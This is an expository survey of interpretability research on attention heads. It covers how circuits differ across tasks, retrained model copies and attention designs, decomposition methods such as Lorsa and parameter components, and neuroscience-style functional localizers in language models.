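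Overlap is also a poor guide to whether a circuit will work on another task. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) compared circuits for editing strings. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped by 0.36 to 0.42, while most pairs overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. Yet these three circuits performed worse on other tasks than the rest.

### One head can carry different information in each task

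Two tasks can need the same head for different reasons. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied heads whose outputs describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 16.25 promotes words such as "cities" when the task is to name a country's capital, and words such as "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. On average, 73% of a task's heads of this kind were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a list of examples, while unrelated tasks often used different heads. A head was included if at least one of its top ten words described the task on at least 10% of prompts, which is a lenient standard.

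Yang and colleagues then inserted the average outputs of these heads into prompts such as "Japan:", which don't specify a task. Outputs from either style of prompt improved the model's answers, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. Ablation can't detect this difference. If two tasks both need head 16.25, removing it will harm both and the specificity gap will be small, even though its output is different for each.

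In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) changed the task without changing the prompt. Their prompts listed three facts about a small network, such as whether there is a link from A to B, and asked about fact 1 or fact 2. They took a vector representing the difference between the two instructions and added it to early activations in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B. Both models then answered about the fact the prompt didn't ask about, on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed.

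The same heads now responded to different information. Mohapatra and Bassett changed one fact at a time and measured how much each head's output changed. In two heads they followed in Gemma, the share of this response due to fact 2 rose by 79 and 97 percentage points when the question asked about fact 1. The heads' effects on later components also shifted toward the pattern the models normally show when the question asks about fact 2. But restoring either head's original output reversed less than 2% of the change in the answer, so neither head alone explains the switch.

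## The same model trained again: do the same heads return?

Nearly every circuit described so far came from one trained copy of a model. If a lab trained GPT-2 small again from a different random start, head 9.9 would probably not be a name mover, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. But another head might copy names instead, as part of a similar circuit.

Under the universality hypothesis, similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which internal representations converge on a shared form, from a weak version, which rests on evidence that similar attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models. Detailed findings about one model are more likely to carry over to others if the strong version is true, but researchers will have to explain every model from scratch if both versions are false.

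### Matching heads between copies

Bali and colleagues tested this on 26 small architectures. Twenty-four of them had 2, 4 or 8 layers, and the other two were versions of GPT-2 small. They trained 50 copies of each smaller architecture and five of each GPT-2 version, for a total of 1,210 models.

They compared heads by their attention patterns, which mean the same thing in every copy, whereas the entries of a head's internal vectors do not. They chose one copy as the anchor and scored each of its heads on 100 prompts:

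1. Take the anchor head and one head from the same layer of another copy. For each prompt, write out each head's attention pattern as a long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists.
2. Average the result over all the prompts.
3. Do the same for every other head in that layer of the other copy, and keep the highest average. This is the anchor head's best match.
4. Repeat this for all the other copies and average the best matches.

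For $N$ copies, the stability of head $h$ is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\;\max_{h'}\;\bar{s}(h, h'),$$

where the sum runs over the other copies, $h'$ is a head in the same layer of copy $n$, and $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity from step 2.

Suppose the anchor head always attends to the previous token, and another copy has two heads in that layer. Head A always attends to the first token. Head B puts 0.8 of its attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one. On a three-token prompt, these are the patterns, with one group of weights for each token:

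| Head | First token | Second token | Third token | Similarity to anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | |
| A | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.98 |

Head B is the best match, at 0.98. If the best match in a third copy scored 0.80, the anchor head's stability would be 0.89.

### The dip in the middle layers

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, about 0.70 in the fifth, and higher again in the last layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was widest in the 8- and 12-layer models, where the least stable layer was usually near the middle. Letting a head match heads in any layer of the other copy raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still had their best match at a similar depth, but the best matches for middle-layer heads were more often in neighboring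 layers.

Part of this dip could arise because matches are harder to find in the middle layers, where Bali and colleagues found that heads within the same layer resemble one another least. If all the heads in a layer have similar patterns, almost any of them will match a head in another copy. Several anchor heads can also share the same best match, since the matching isn't one-to-one. A useful baseline would be each head's closest match among the other heads in its own copy.

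Stability also fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Bali and colleagues suggest that longer prompts allow more variation in how tokens interact. But some of the fall comes from the score itself, because short prompts make different heads look alike. Head A in the example scored 0.67, even though it follows a different rule from the anchor head. The two heads agree at the first token, which can only attend to itself, and at the second, where the first token is also the previous one. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, they would score $2/n$, which is 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for 50.

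The training algorithm also affected stability. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, so Bali and colleagues retrained every architecture with AdamW, a version of the usual Adam algorithm that also shrinks the weights a little at each step (weight decay). Stability rose clearly in the deeper models and in all the models without MLP blocks, and the models still predicted new text about as well. A lab could therefore use AdamW to make its models' heads more repeatable, at least at this scale.

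Bali and colleagues also zeroed each head in the anchor copy and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In deeper layers, zeroing the less stable heads tended to hurt prediction more than zeroing others in the same layer. They conclude that the most important heads may be the hardest to reproduce, but they describe the correlations within layers as small and somewhat noisy.

There may also be a simpler reason why stable heads in late layers matter less. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in deeper layers, ablating heads that attend mostly to the first token has little effect. Such heads would have nearly the same pattern in every copy, so they would score as very stable despite their small effect. Bali and colleagues could check this by recalculating the correlations without them.

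### Is a similar pattern the same function?

An attention pattern doesn't show what a head writes. Name movers and negative name movers both attend to "Mary" but have opposite effects on that name's score, so the stability score could match a name mover in one copy with a negative name mover in another.

The attention pattern also leaves out the length of the vectors a head copies. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector copied from that token. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 gives 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 gives 0.5, so the token with less attention contributes more. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) discusses the extreme case, in which a head puts all its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero and outputs almost nothing.

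The score can also miss a shared function. In the indirect-object circuit, duplicate-token heads and induction heads send the same signal but attend to different tokens. If one copy of the model used duplicate-token heads to send that signal and another used induction heads, the two copies would look unstable.

The scores are therefore good evidence of where heads attend but weaker evidence of what they do. Bali and colleagues warn that reported circuits may be accidents of one training run, but they didn't trace any circuits in the retrained copies. A stronger test would also compare the heads' OV circuits and check whether ablating matched heads harms the same predictions.

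### A steadier residual stream

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, which could explain how copies with different heads produce similar outputs. They measured the heads by the cosine similarity of their attention patterns, and the stream by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two copies treat the same inputs as similar to each other and ignores any rotation of the vectors. These are different scales, so a higher number on one doesn't by itself show greater stability.

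*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) gives more direct evidence. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of one copy of Pythia-70M and applied it to eight other copies. In the middle and later layers, it reconstructed their activations worse than a constant guess would have. After McCann rotated the other copies' vectors to line up with the first copy's, using one rotation for each pair of copies at each point in the network, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of the variation. The copies store much of the same information in different directions.

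Individual features matched less closely. Even after the rotation, a feature's activity in one copy had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 with its activity in another, depending on the layer.

McCann also tested whether components do the same work in each copy, using a two-layer transformer that checks sequences of brackets. After aligning the copies, McCann used the effect of removing each of ten components in one copy to predict the effects in four others. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, although the copies' outputs were almost identical. The alignment was far from exact, so some of the mismatch could come from pairing the wrong components. Still, the result suggests that copies can share an overall computation but divide it differently among their components.

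### Heads that change jobs during training

Heads can also change roles within a single training run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for four tasks, including the indirect-object task and Greater-Than.

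In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training, then suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, which promotes the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost that role late in training, just as head 11.0 took it on. Performance on the tasks barely changed. An explanation that correctly named these heads at one point in training would have been wrong later.

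To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided the indirect-object circuit into three steps. For each one, they measured the effect of ablating the heads of the expected kind, as a share of the effect of ablating all the heads that could contribute:

- name movers and copy-suppression heads acting on the output;
- S-inhibition heads acting on the name movers;
- induction and duplicate-token heads acting on the S-inhibition heads.

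The first share stayed above 70%, and the others were generally above 50%. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles. The shares were also high in larger Pythia models. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm persists while the heads that carry it out change.

This is good evidence that the same kinds of head keep producing much of the effect. It is weaker evidence that the whole algorithm is the same, because a share of 50% means that unclassified heads produce the other half. The test for the third step was also lenient, since a head qualified if its induction or duplicate-token score was above average.

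The circuits also differed in some details. Pythia-160M used no duplicate-token heads, although larger models did. Copy-suppression heads helped with the task in Pythia by lowering the score of the wrong name, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the score of the right one. Larger models had larger circuits, with more heads sharing each role, so a larger model may have several name movers even if a small one has only one.

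Tigges and colleagues studied one family of models, with one training run per model size, on tasks simple enough for small models to do. They think harder tasks may give different results because they allow more possible algorithms.

### Previous-token heads: regular in time, less so in place

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compares previous-token heads across nine retrained copies of each of four Pythia models, which range from 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott ran ten English stories through each copy and measured the average attention each head gave to the token just before the current one.

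Strong previous-token attention appeared at about the same point in nearly every copy, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score across all the models. Larger models developed previous-token heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

The heads' positions were less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, they appeared in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others. Trott's curve plots the highest score of any head at each step, so it shows that some head takes on this pattern on schedule, not that the same head does so throughout. Trott also didn't test what these heads contribute to the model's predictions.

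In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) show that the positions of the heads implementing an algorithm can vary between training runs while the algorithm stays the same. They trained a transformer with three layers and one head per layer on a task that requires induction. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so it can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The random initialization determined which pair formed the circuit.

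Predicting where a circuit will form is difficult even in this tiny model, because the outcome doesn't depend only on which circuit's own weights start out largest. Larger starting weights in one part of the layer-1-and-2 circuit seemed to make the layer-1-and-3 circuit more likely to form, even though the latter doesn't use that part. Comparing copies layer by layer would make the three outcomes look different, although the model performs induction in all of them.

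### What a claim about one model can support

Trott argues that researchers should state in what respect they expect a finding to carry over to other models, and proposes five possibilities:

| Kind of correspondence | What the models share | Trott's evidence for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Heads that do the same job | Attention patterns only |
| Developmental | When those heads appear in training | Strong |
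| Positional | The layer or relative depth of those heads | Limited |
| Relational | How those heads interact with other components | Not tested |
| Configurational | The geometry of their weights or activations | Not tested |

Only the functional kind is necessary for saying that two models have the same circuit. The others make the claim more precise and can strengthen it. Under this scheme, finding that head 9.9 copies names in GPT-2 small supports no prediction about head 9.9 in a retrained copy, but it could support the prediction that some head in the later layers copies names and depends on S-inhibition heads. How far to extend that prediction depends on what the models have in common, such as architecture, training data and size. Trott adds that nobody yet knows what a representative sample of language models would be.

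Trott argues that even if automated methods could find the circuits in each new model, researchers would still need a way to describe how the models resemble each other and differ. Someone who only wants to monitor one deployed model has less need to generalize across models, but still needs a method that gives the same answer when run twice. The methods in earlier sections often failed to do this.

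Whether circuits are universal also depends on how abstractly one describes them. Earlier researchers reported that small networks trained on the same modular addition problems (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) learned entirely separate circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes this, arguing that all the architectures it studied represent the numbers on the same class of geometric shapes. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of computer code and found circuits for the same concepts in both, but the models processed those concepts at different depths and built the circuits differently over the layers.

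However, two models are more likely to match when they are described more abstractly. "Both models output the right name" is true of any two models that can do the indirect-object task, regardless of how they do it. A claim that two models share an algorithm is informative only if an experiment could disprove it. The shares that Tigges and colleagues measured meet this standard, because they would have dropped if other kinds of head had taken over.

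### Does the design of attention matter?

Some of the variation between models may come from how their attention works. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which saves memory, several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia models, which use the standard design, with Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped one. Venkatesh ablated the most important heads one after another and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage to a task:

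| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts that all models in the family knew | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts that this model knew | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen2.5 circuits were more concentrated than Pythia's on every task. They were also more consistent across inputs. The same heads mattered most for both sets of facts, while Pythia's most important heads changed. Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than model size does, and that large models with grouped attention may be easier to interpret than researchers expect.

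But the ablations aren't equivalent, because six or seven heads share each set of keys and values in these Qwen2.5 models, and removing one set disables every head that shares it. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could therefore affect up to 42 heads, more than the 28 that Venkatesh removed from Pythia-6.9B on the induction task. This difference can't explain the much larger gap on facts that all models in the family knew.

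A concentrated effect also isn't necessarily specific to one task. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both the indirect-object task and factual recall was in layer 0. Heads there read the token vectors before any other component has added to them, so they can't carry out the later steps of the indirect-object algorithm. They may supply basic information that nearly every task needs. Venkatesh ran the control ablations in other layers and didn't include an unrelated task to test whether the damage was general.

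The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and Venkatesh prompted them with factual questions in different formats. Any of these could contribute to the difference. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) offers another hint that design matters. It studied a model with multi-head latent attention, which computes keys and values from one compressed vector, and found all five of the model's induction heads in layer 12. The paper suggests that the shared vector makes it efficient for induction heads to form in the same layer. Retraining the model from several random starts would show whether its induction heads form in a single layer every time.

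## When one computation is spread over several heads

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained on artificial data, for which the researchers know in advance what the model should compute. On ordinary text, a head whose behavior looks disordered might be doing part of a precise computation, but researchers can't check this because they don't know what the computation should be.

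The data come from factored processes, in which several hidden processes run side by side. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) uses five processes. At each step, three of them each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Each combination of five symbols becomes a single token, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens. The model receives only the token, such as number 347, with no indication that it has parts.

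If the processes don't affect one another, the model can predict the next token just as well by keeping a separate estimate of each process's hidden state as by tracking every combination of states together. Tracking the combinations would take 242 dimensions of the residual stream, while five separate estimates take only 10. The transformers used about 10, and they stored the five estimates in subspaces (sets of directions) at right angles to one another. Often, though, the attention heads did not each update a single estimate.

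### Training fixes only the sum

Later components read the sum of the heads' outputs. Suppose an earlier token should move one of the estimates by 1.0. Head A could write 1.0 and head B nothing, or they could write 0.6 and 0.4. Both splits produce the same predictions, so the training loss doesn't favor either. But ablating head A removes the whole update in the first case and only 60% of it in the second.

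*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found that some heads specialize in one process, some combine with other heads to update one process, and some contribute to several processes at once. The arrangement depends on the number of heads, the course of training, and the process's spectrum, which determines how a token's influence changes with distance.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, show why the spectrum matters, using a single process with three hidden states. Let $x$ be the probability of moving to each of the other two states. For every step into the past, a token's influence on the estimate is multiplied by

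$$\zeta = 1 - 3x.$$

If $x$ is 0.1, a token's influence shrinks with distance to 0.7, 0.49, 0.34 and so on. One head can produce this by attending less to more distant tokens. If $x$ is 0.5, the process always leaves its current state, and $\zeta$ is −0.5. The influence is then −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on, because evidence that the process was in state 1 one step ago is evidence that it is now in another state. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't keep reversing a token's effect as the distance grows. Models with one head did worse on such data. In the model with two heads, the heads learned to write in opposite directions, with one supplying the positive contributions and the other the negative ones.

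Here the model needs two heads to track one process. One head may also be able to track two processes, because it applies the same attention weights to everything it copies. That would work best if the influence of past tokens faded at the same rate in both processes, which is probably partly why the spectrum affects how the model divides the computation among heads.

Effective subspace attention is the sum, across heads, of each head's attention weight times what its OV circuit writes to one subspace. Suppose head A gives a token a weight of 0.2 and writes 3 units per unit of attention, while head B gives it a weight of 0.1 and writes 4 units. Their joint contribution is 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.0. In another copy of the model, head A might have a weight of 0.5 and write 2 units, with head B contributing nothing. The attention patterns would look unrelated, but the total would still be 1.0.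 Something like this could explain why McCann's retrained bracket checkers gave almost identical outputs although their components seemed to divide the work differently.

The measure works well here because the researchers know which subspaces to examine. In a language model, they would have to find the right subspaces first.

### Attention superposition

Attention superposition requires heads to share a job while also carrying other functions. A toy model with one layer and two heads shows how this can work. It reads a list of integers that ends in 0. Two of the integers are between 1 and 4, and the rest are noise. Each pair has its own arbitrary answer, which the model should predict next. For example, a list with a 1 and a 4 should be followed by 3.

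Each head attends almost entirely to one number, which it selects by a fixed order of preference:

- **Head A:** 2, then 3, then 4, then 1.
- **Head B:** 1, then 4, then 3, then 2.

Because the orders are opposite, the two heads together always attend to both numbers. Suppose the list contains 3 and 4. Head A attends to the 3. It would have attended to a 2 if there had been one, so the other number must be 1, 3 or 4, and the head raises the scores of the answers for those three pairs. Head B attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, so it raises the scores of the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one whose score both heads raise.

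The model solved the task perfectly. Both heads contribute to every pair, and for most pairs neither could produce the answer alone. Their attention patterns also show only half of the mechanism. They show that head A attended to the 3, but not that its output depends on there being no 2. The researchers found that a single head could solve the task if its vectors had at least four dimensions. The heads in this model had five, so the model used two heads when one could have been enough.

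In May 2026, Luger and colleagues at Anthropic said they suspected that language models also have attention superposition but knew of no confirmed example in a real model. They would like to see a behavior that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when a few heads are viewed together. The line-breaking heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 don't qualify, because each makes sense by itself. Luger and colleagues also think it is unclear whether the existing toy models capture anything that happens in real heads.

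### Several jobs without superposition

Some researchers treat polysemantic heads as evidence of attention superposition, by analogy with neurons. Luger and colleagues argue that the analogy fails.

When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. If it responds equally to academic citations and Korean text, it adds the same vector in both cases, say (3, 0). Later components need other neurons to distinguish the two, so the information is in superposition by definition. A head's output can vary in many dimensions, often 64 or 128, so a head could write (3, 0) for a year and (0, 3) for a split word, and later components could distinguish them from that head's output alone.

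The survey of GPT-2 small found that most heads have several jobs, but it doesn't show that those jobs are spread over several heads. If a head has several jobs without superposition, researchers can try to split it into smaller heads and ignore the rest of the layer. Luger and colleagues don't know whether the line-width head is of this kind. *Beyond Components* reports independent computations within single heads after splitting the heads into orthogonal directions.

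Even a head with only one job may be hard to describe if the job is high-rank, meaning it uses many independent directions. A rank-1 OV circuit reads one number from a token and writes it along one direction, which is enough to promote "bay" after "keep … at". An induction head has to copy almost any token, so it needs many directions. Luger and colleagues think the answer-selection head may also need many. They don't know whether most attention functions need only two to six dimensions, few enough that researchers have managed to interpret such functions before, or whether some need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

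### Autoencoders and multitoken transcoders

Researchers have proposed several units to replace heads. For their survey, Kissane and colleagues used attention-output autoencoders to look for features in the output of a whole layer. If two heads each write part of a feature, the parts add up to one direction, which an autoencoder can find. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report that these features are broadly interpretable and include some for induction and for continuing sequences.

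But the autoencoder works on the heads' outputs, so it can't explain why the heads attended where they did. Its features also aren't tied to particular heads, because different heads can supply the same feature on different prompts.

Jermyn and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers of an 18-layer model at once. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They take this as evidence that some features extend across layers. However, they chose these layers because both contained clear induction heads. Two complete induction mechanisms would often be active on the same text, so one shared feature could describe both.

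A multitoken transcoder also models how information moves from one token to another. Each of its features works in three steps:

1. An encoder computes how active the feature is at each token.
2. The feature moves this activity to later tokens using its own fixed mix of the real heads' attention patterns, such as 0.7 of one head's pattern plus 0.3 of another's.
3. A decoder converts the result into a vector, which becomes part of the predicted output.

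Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000-feature transcoders, each on a single layer of the 18-layer model. One feature attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. The induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often had nearly the same mix of heads.

They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and those features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition. Features that can mix heads might have some of this advantage even if every function belonged to one head, because they have more ways to fit the data. The result is also an average over many features, so it isn't the specific example that Luger and colleagues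 are looking for.

Multitoken transcoders reuse the model's own attention patterns, so they don't explain the QK circuit either. In a multiple-choice question, this leaves out the most interesting part, how the model selects the option to attend to. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from rank-1 pairs, each with one direction for the query and one for the key, but couldn't match the real patterns closely with a reasonable number of active pairs. However many pairs they added, roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. They suspect that QK circuits need units with more dimensions, although a problem with their training setup could also be the cause.

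### Lorsa: thousands of small heads

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* introduces Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 heads in each layer, and only the 64 most active contribute at any token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the 32 in each layer, and only 128 contribute at any token. Each small head copies one number from the tokens it attends to and writes it along one direction. Unlike a multitoken transcoder, Lorsa learns its own QK circuits, although each circuit is shared by 64 or 128 small heads to limit the number of parameters.

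Lorsa recovered narrower versions of many known heads, including induction, successor, name-mover and copy-suppression heads. It also revealed how Llama handles the first number in "36+62=". One small head responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number all three respond to.

About 25% of the small heads draw on several of the original heads, which suggests that most small heads belong mainly to one. Not all of that 25% are clear cases of superposition. For example, a small head that performs induction for the word "you" is divided almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7 in Pythia-160M, but both are induction heads and may duplicate each other.

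Because each small head writes along only one direction, Lorsa has to split a broad behavior into many parts, such as separate induction heads for "you", last names, abbreviations and Italian text. Luger and colleagues point out that autoencoders and multitoken transcoders have the same problem, and that copying might be easier to understand as one high-rank behavior.

Lorsa's QK circuits are no simpler than those of the original heads. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers gave these circuits fewer dimensions than the original heads had. So although a small head's output is easy to describe, the reason it attends to a token can be as complicated as in the full head.

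### Parameter components

Autoencoders, transcoders and Lorsa all learn new parts that imitate a layer's output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead split up the model's own weights in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They tested the method on a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer.

The method approximates each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

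$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Piece $c$ measures how much of its input lies along $v_c$ and writes a proportional amount along $u_c$. Training adjusts the pieces so that they add up to the original weights and as few as possible are needed at any token. The model should also give nearly the same output when the other pieces are switched off, fully or partly, in any combination.

The last requirement is the strictest. Suppose piece A adds 1 to a score and piece B subtracts 1. Switching off both leaves the score unchanged, so both would count as unnecessary under a looser test. But switching off just one changes the score by 1, so both must count as necessary under this method. Training includes an adversarial search for the combinations of pieces that do the most damage when switched off.

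The finished decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which around 205 were necessary at a typical token. When Bushnaq and colleagues made between half and four times as many pieces available, the method used about the same number. This is a good sign, since other methods tend to split features into ever narrower ones when more are available.

The pieces also help explain why heads attend where they do. A head's attention score can be written as a sum over pairs of one query piece and one key piece, so researchers can see which pairs contributed most. The query and key matrices cover all the heads in a layer, and most pieces have weights in every head.

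Bushnaq and colleagues used this to study previous-token behavior in layer 1. Head 1.1 is a previous-token head by the usual definition, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but most other heads in the layer also attend there to some extent. They found that one query piece and one key piece, each necessary on over 96% of tokens, drive this behavior in several heads at once. Of all the query pieces, only this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens when ablated. Ablating only head 1.1 would therefore leave part of the behavior in place.

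The heads follow the same rule for where to attend but seem to copy different information. Their OV circuits read from parts of the residual stream that overlap about as much as expected by chance, or slightly less. Together, the heads may carry more information about the previous token than one head could.

The same query piece also combines with another key piece to attend to punctuation and line breaks, at distances that vary by head. Other functions are concentrated in fewer heads. For example, the pieces that connect "is" to an earlier "it" or "there" act mainly in head 1.3, with a smaller effect in head 1.5.

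Bushnaq and colleagues published these results one day after Luger and colleagues said they knew of no confirmed example of attention superposition. The previous-token behavior is a strong candidate, but it isn't quite what Luger and colleagues asked for, because head 1.1 is fairly easy to interpret alone. The method could also exaggerate how much the heads share. If each head had its own previous-token mechanism but all of them read the same direction, one piece covering every head would describe them more compactly than six separate pieces. Ablating that piece would then affect all the heads, as Bushnaq and colleagues observed.

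The decomposition is also far from exact. With only the necessary pieces running, the model predicted text about as well as the original did after 8–12% of its training. A longer adversarial search than the one used in training could find combinations that ruined the output completely.

This weakness matters for circuits too. In "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues found a small circuit and a large one for this prediction:

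| Pieces in the circuit | Probability of "her" with the other pieces off | Probability of "her" with the worst combination found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

In the six-piece circuit, some pieces carry the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and the others encode that a pronoun often follows "lost". None of the six suppresses competing words, so switching some of the other pieces back on can destroy the prediction. The circuit still looks like a complete explanation, and it would pass a test that checks only whether it gives the right answer when run alone. Bushnaq and colleagues expect many published circuits to have this problem. They accept, though, that an explanation doesn't have to survive every combination of pieces, and the worst combinations may never arise when the real model runs.

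The larger circuits also changed with the prompt. When "prince" replaced "princess", the circuit for "his" had 160 pieces, of which 95 also appeared in the circuit for "her". The two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.44, though their prompts differ by one word before the prediction. Some of this difference is real, since the pieces that carry femaleness were missing from the circuit for "his". Measuring how much is noise would require extracting the circuit for the same prompt several times.

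## Functional regions located with methods from brain research

Neuroscientists often explain an ability by the part of the brain that supports it, without knowing what each neuron there does. Several groups have tried the same approach on language models by looking for functional regions, which are large groups of units that share a function, such as responding to language or helping with arithmetic.

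The word "region" can mislead, because a region's members are usually scattered over many layers, among the members of other regions. Neurons within a layer also have no meaningful positions, because their order is arbitrary. Some researchers use blocks of consecutive layers as larger units instead of regions. So far, researchers have mostly built regions from residual-stream entries, MLP neurons or learned features. Attention heads exchange information with these units but aren't members of the regions.

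### How a functional localizer works

A functional localizer is a short experiment that finds a brain region by comparing responses to two conditions. To find the language network, neuroscientists scan people while they read sentences and while they read strings of made-up words. They keep the areas that respond more strongly to sentences, which excludes areas that handle vision because those respond about equally to both.

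AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same contrast on 18 language models:

1. Show the model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and record the residual stream after every layer. Each entry of the vector after each layer counts as one unit. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and 4,096 entries, which gives 131,072 units.
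2. For each unit, compute how reliably it responds more strongly to sentences:

$$t = \frac{m_s - m_n}{\sqrt{v_s/240 + v_n/240}},$$

where $m_s$ and $m_n$ are its average activations on sentences and non-words, and $v_s$ and $v_n$ are the variances.

3. Keep the units with the highest $t$ from anywhere in the model, usually the top 1%. In the Llama model, that is about 1,300 units.
4. Set these units to zero and test the model, then do the same with random sets of equal size.

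If a unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, with a variance of 0.25 for both, $t$ is about 4.4. Because the residual stream carries its entries forward from layer to layer, the localizer can select nearly the same value in several layers and count it as several units.

### Removing the language units

The ablations covered ten of the models. The researchers show sample outputs from five models, all of which continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" before ablation. Without its top 1% of language units, Mistral-7B mostly repeated the word "fool", but it still completed the sentence correctly when random units were removed instead. On three sets of language tests, removing 0.125% of units lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations when they were language units and by 0.1 when they were chosen at random. The models became much worse at judging whether a sentence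 is grammatical, for example, but less so at judging whether a passage answers a question.

The units also behaved consistently on new inputs. They responded to normal, scrambled and nonsense sentences in a pattern similar to that of the brain's language network. They also responded more strongly to ordinary language than to equations or computer code.

This is good evidence that the units matter, but not that they matter only for language. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. A language model receives every problem as text, and AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that it can't process the question without its language units. Because it then fails at every task, this method can't test whether the units are specific to language.

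Two other localizers gave uneven results. For reasoning, the researchers compared hard arithmetic problems with easy ones, removed the top 1% of units, and tested the models on multiple-choice mathematics questions. If the units supported demanding thought, removing them should have hurt performance most on the harder questions, but this happened in only three of ten models. For social reasoning, they compared stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. Only four of ten models answered questions about false beliefs worse after losing the selected units than after losing random ones. This localizer used only ten stories of each kind, so many of its units could have been selected by chance. Each result also depends on a single benchmark.

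Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suggest another explanation for the damage to language. A few units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer, and just storing these activations imprecisely can ruin a model's output. If the localizer selected some of these units, zeroing them would severely damage the output whatever their function.

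They argue that the localizer is prone to select outliers because large activations produce large differences. However, large activations alone don't make a unit more likely to be selected, since multiplying all of its activations by 20 leaves $t$ unchanged. Outliers could still qualify if they respond differently to real text and non-words, and a small random set of units would usually miss them. Comparing the language units with random units of equally large activation would be a better test.

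### Is there a single language network?

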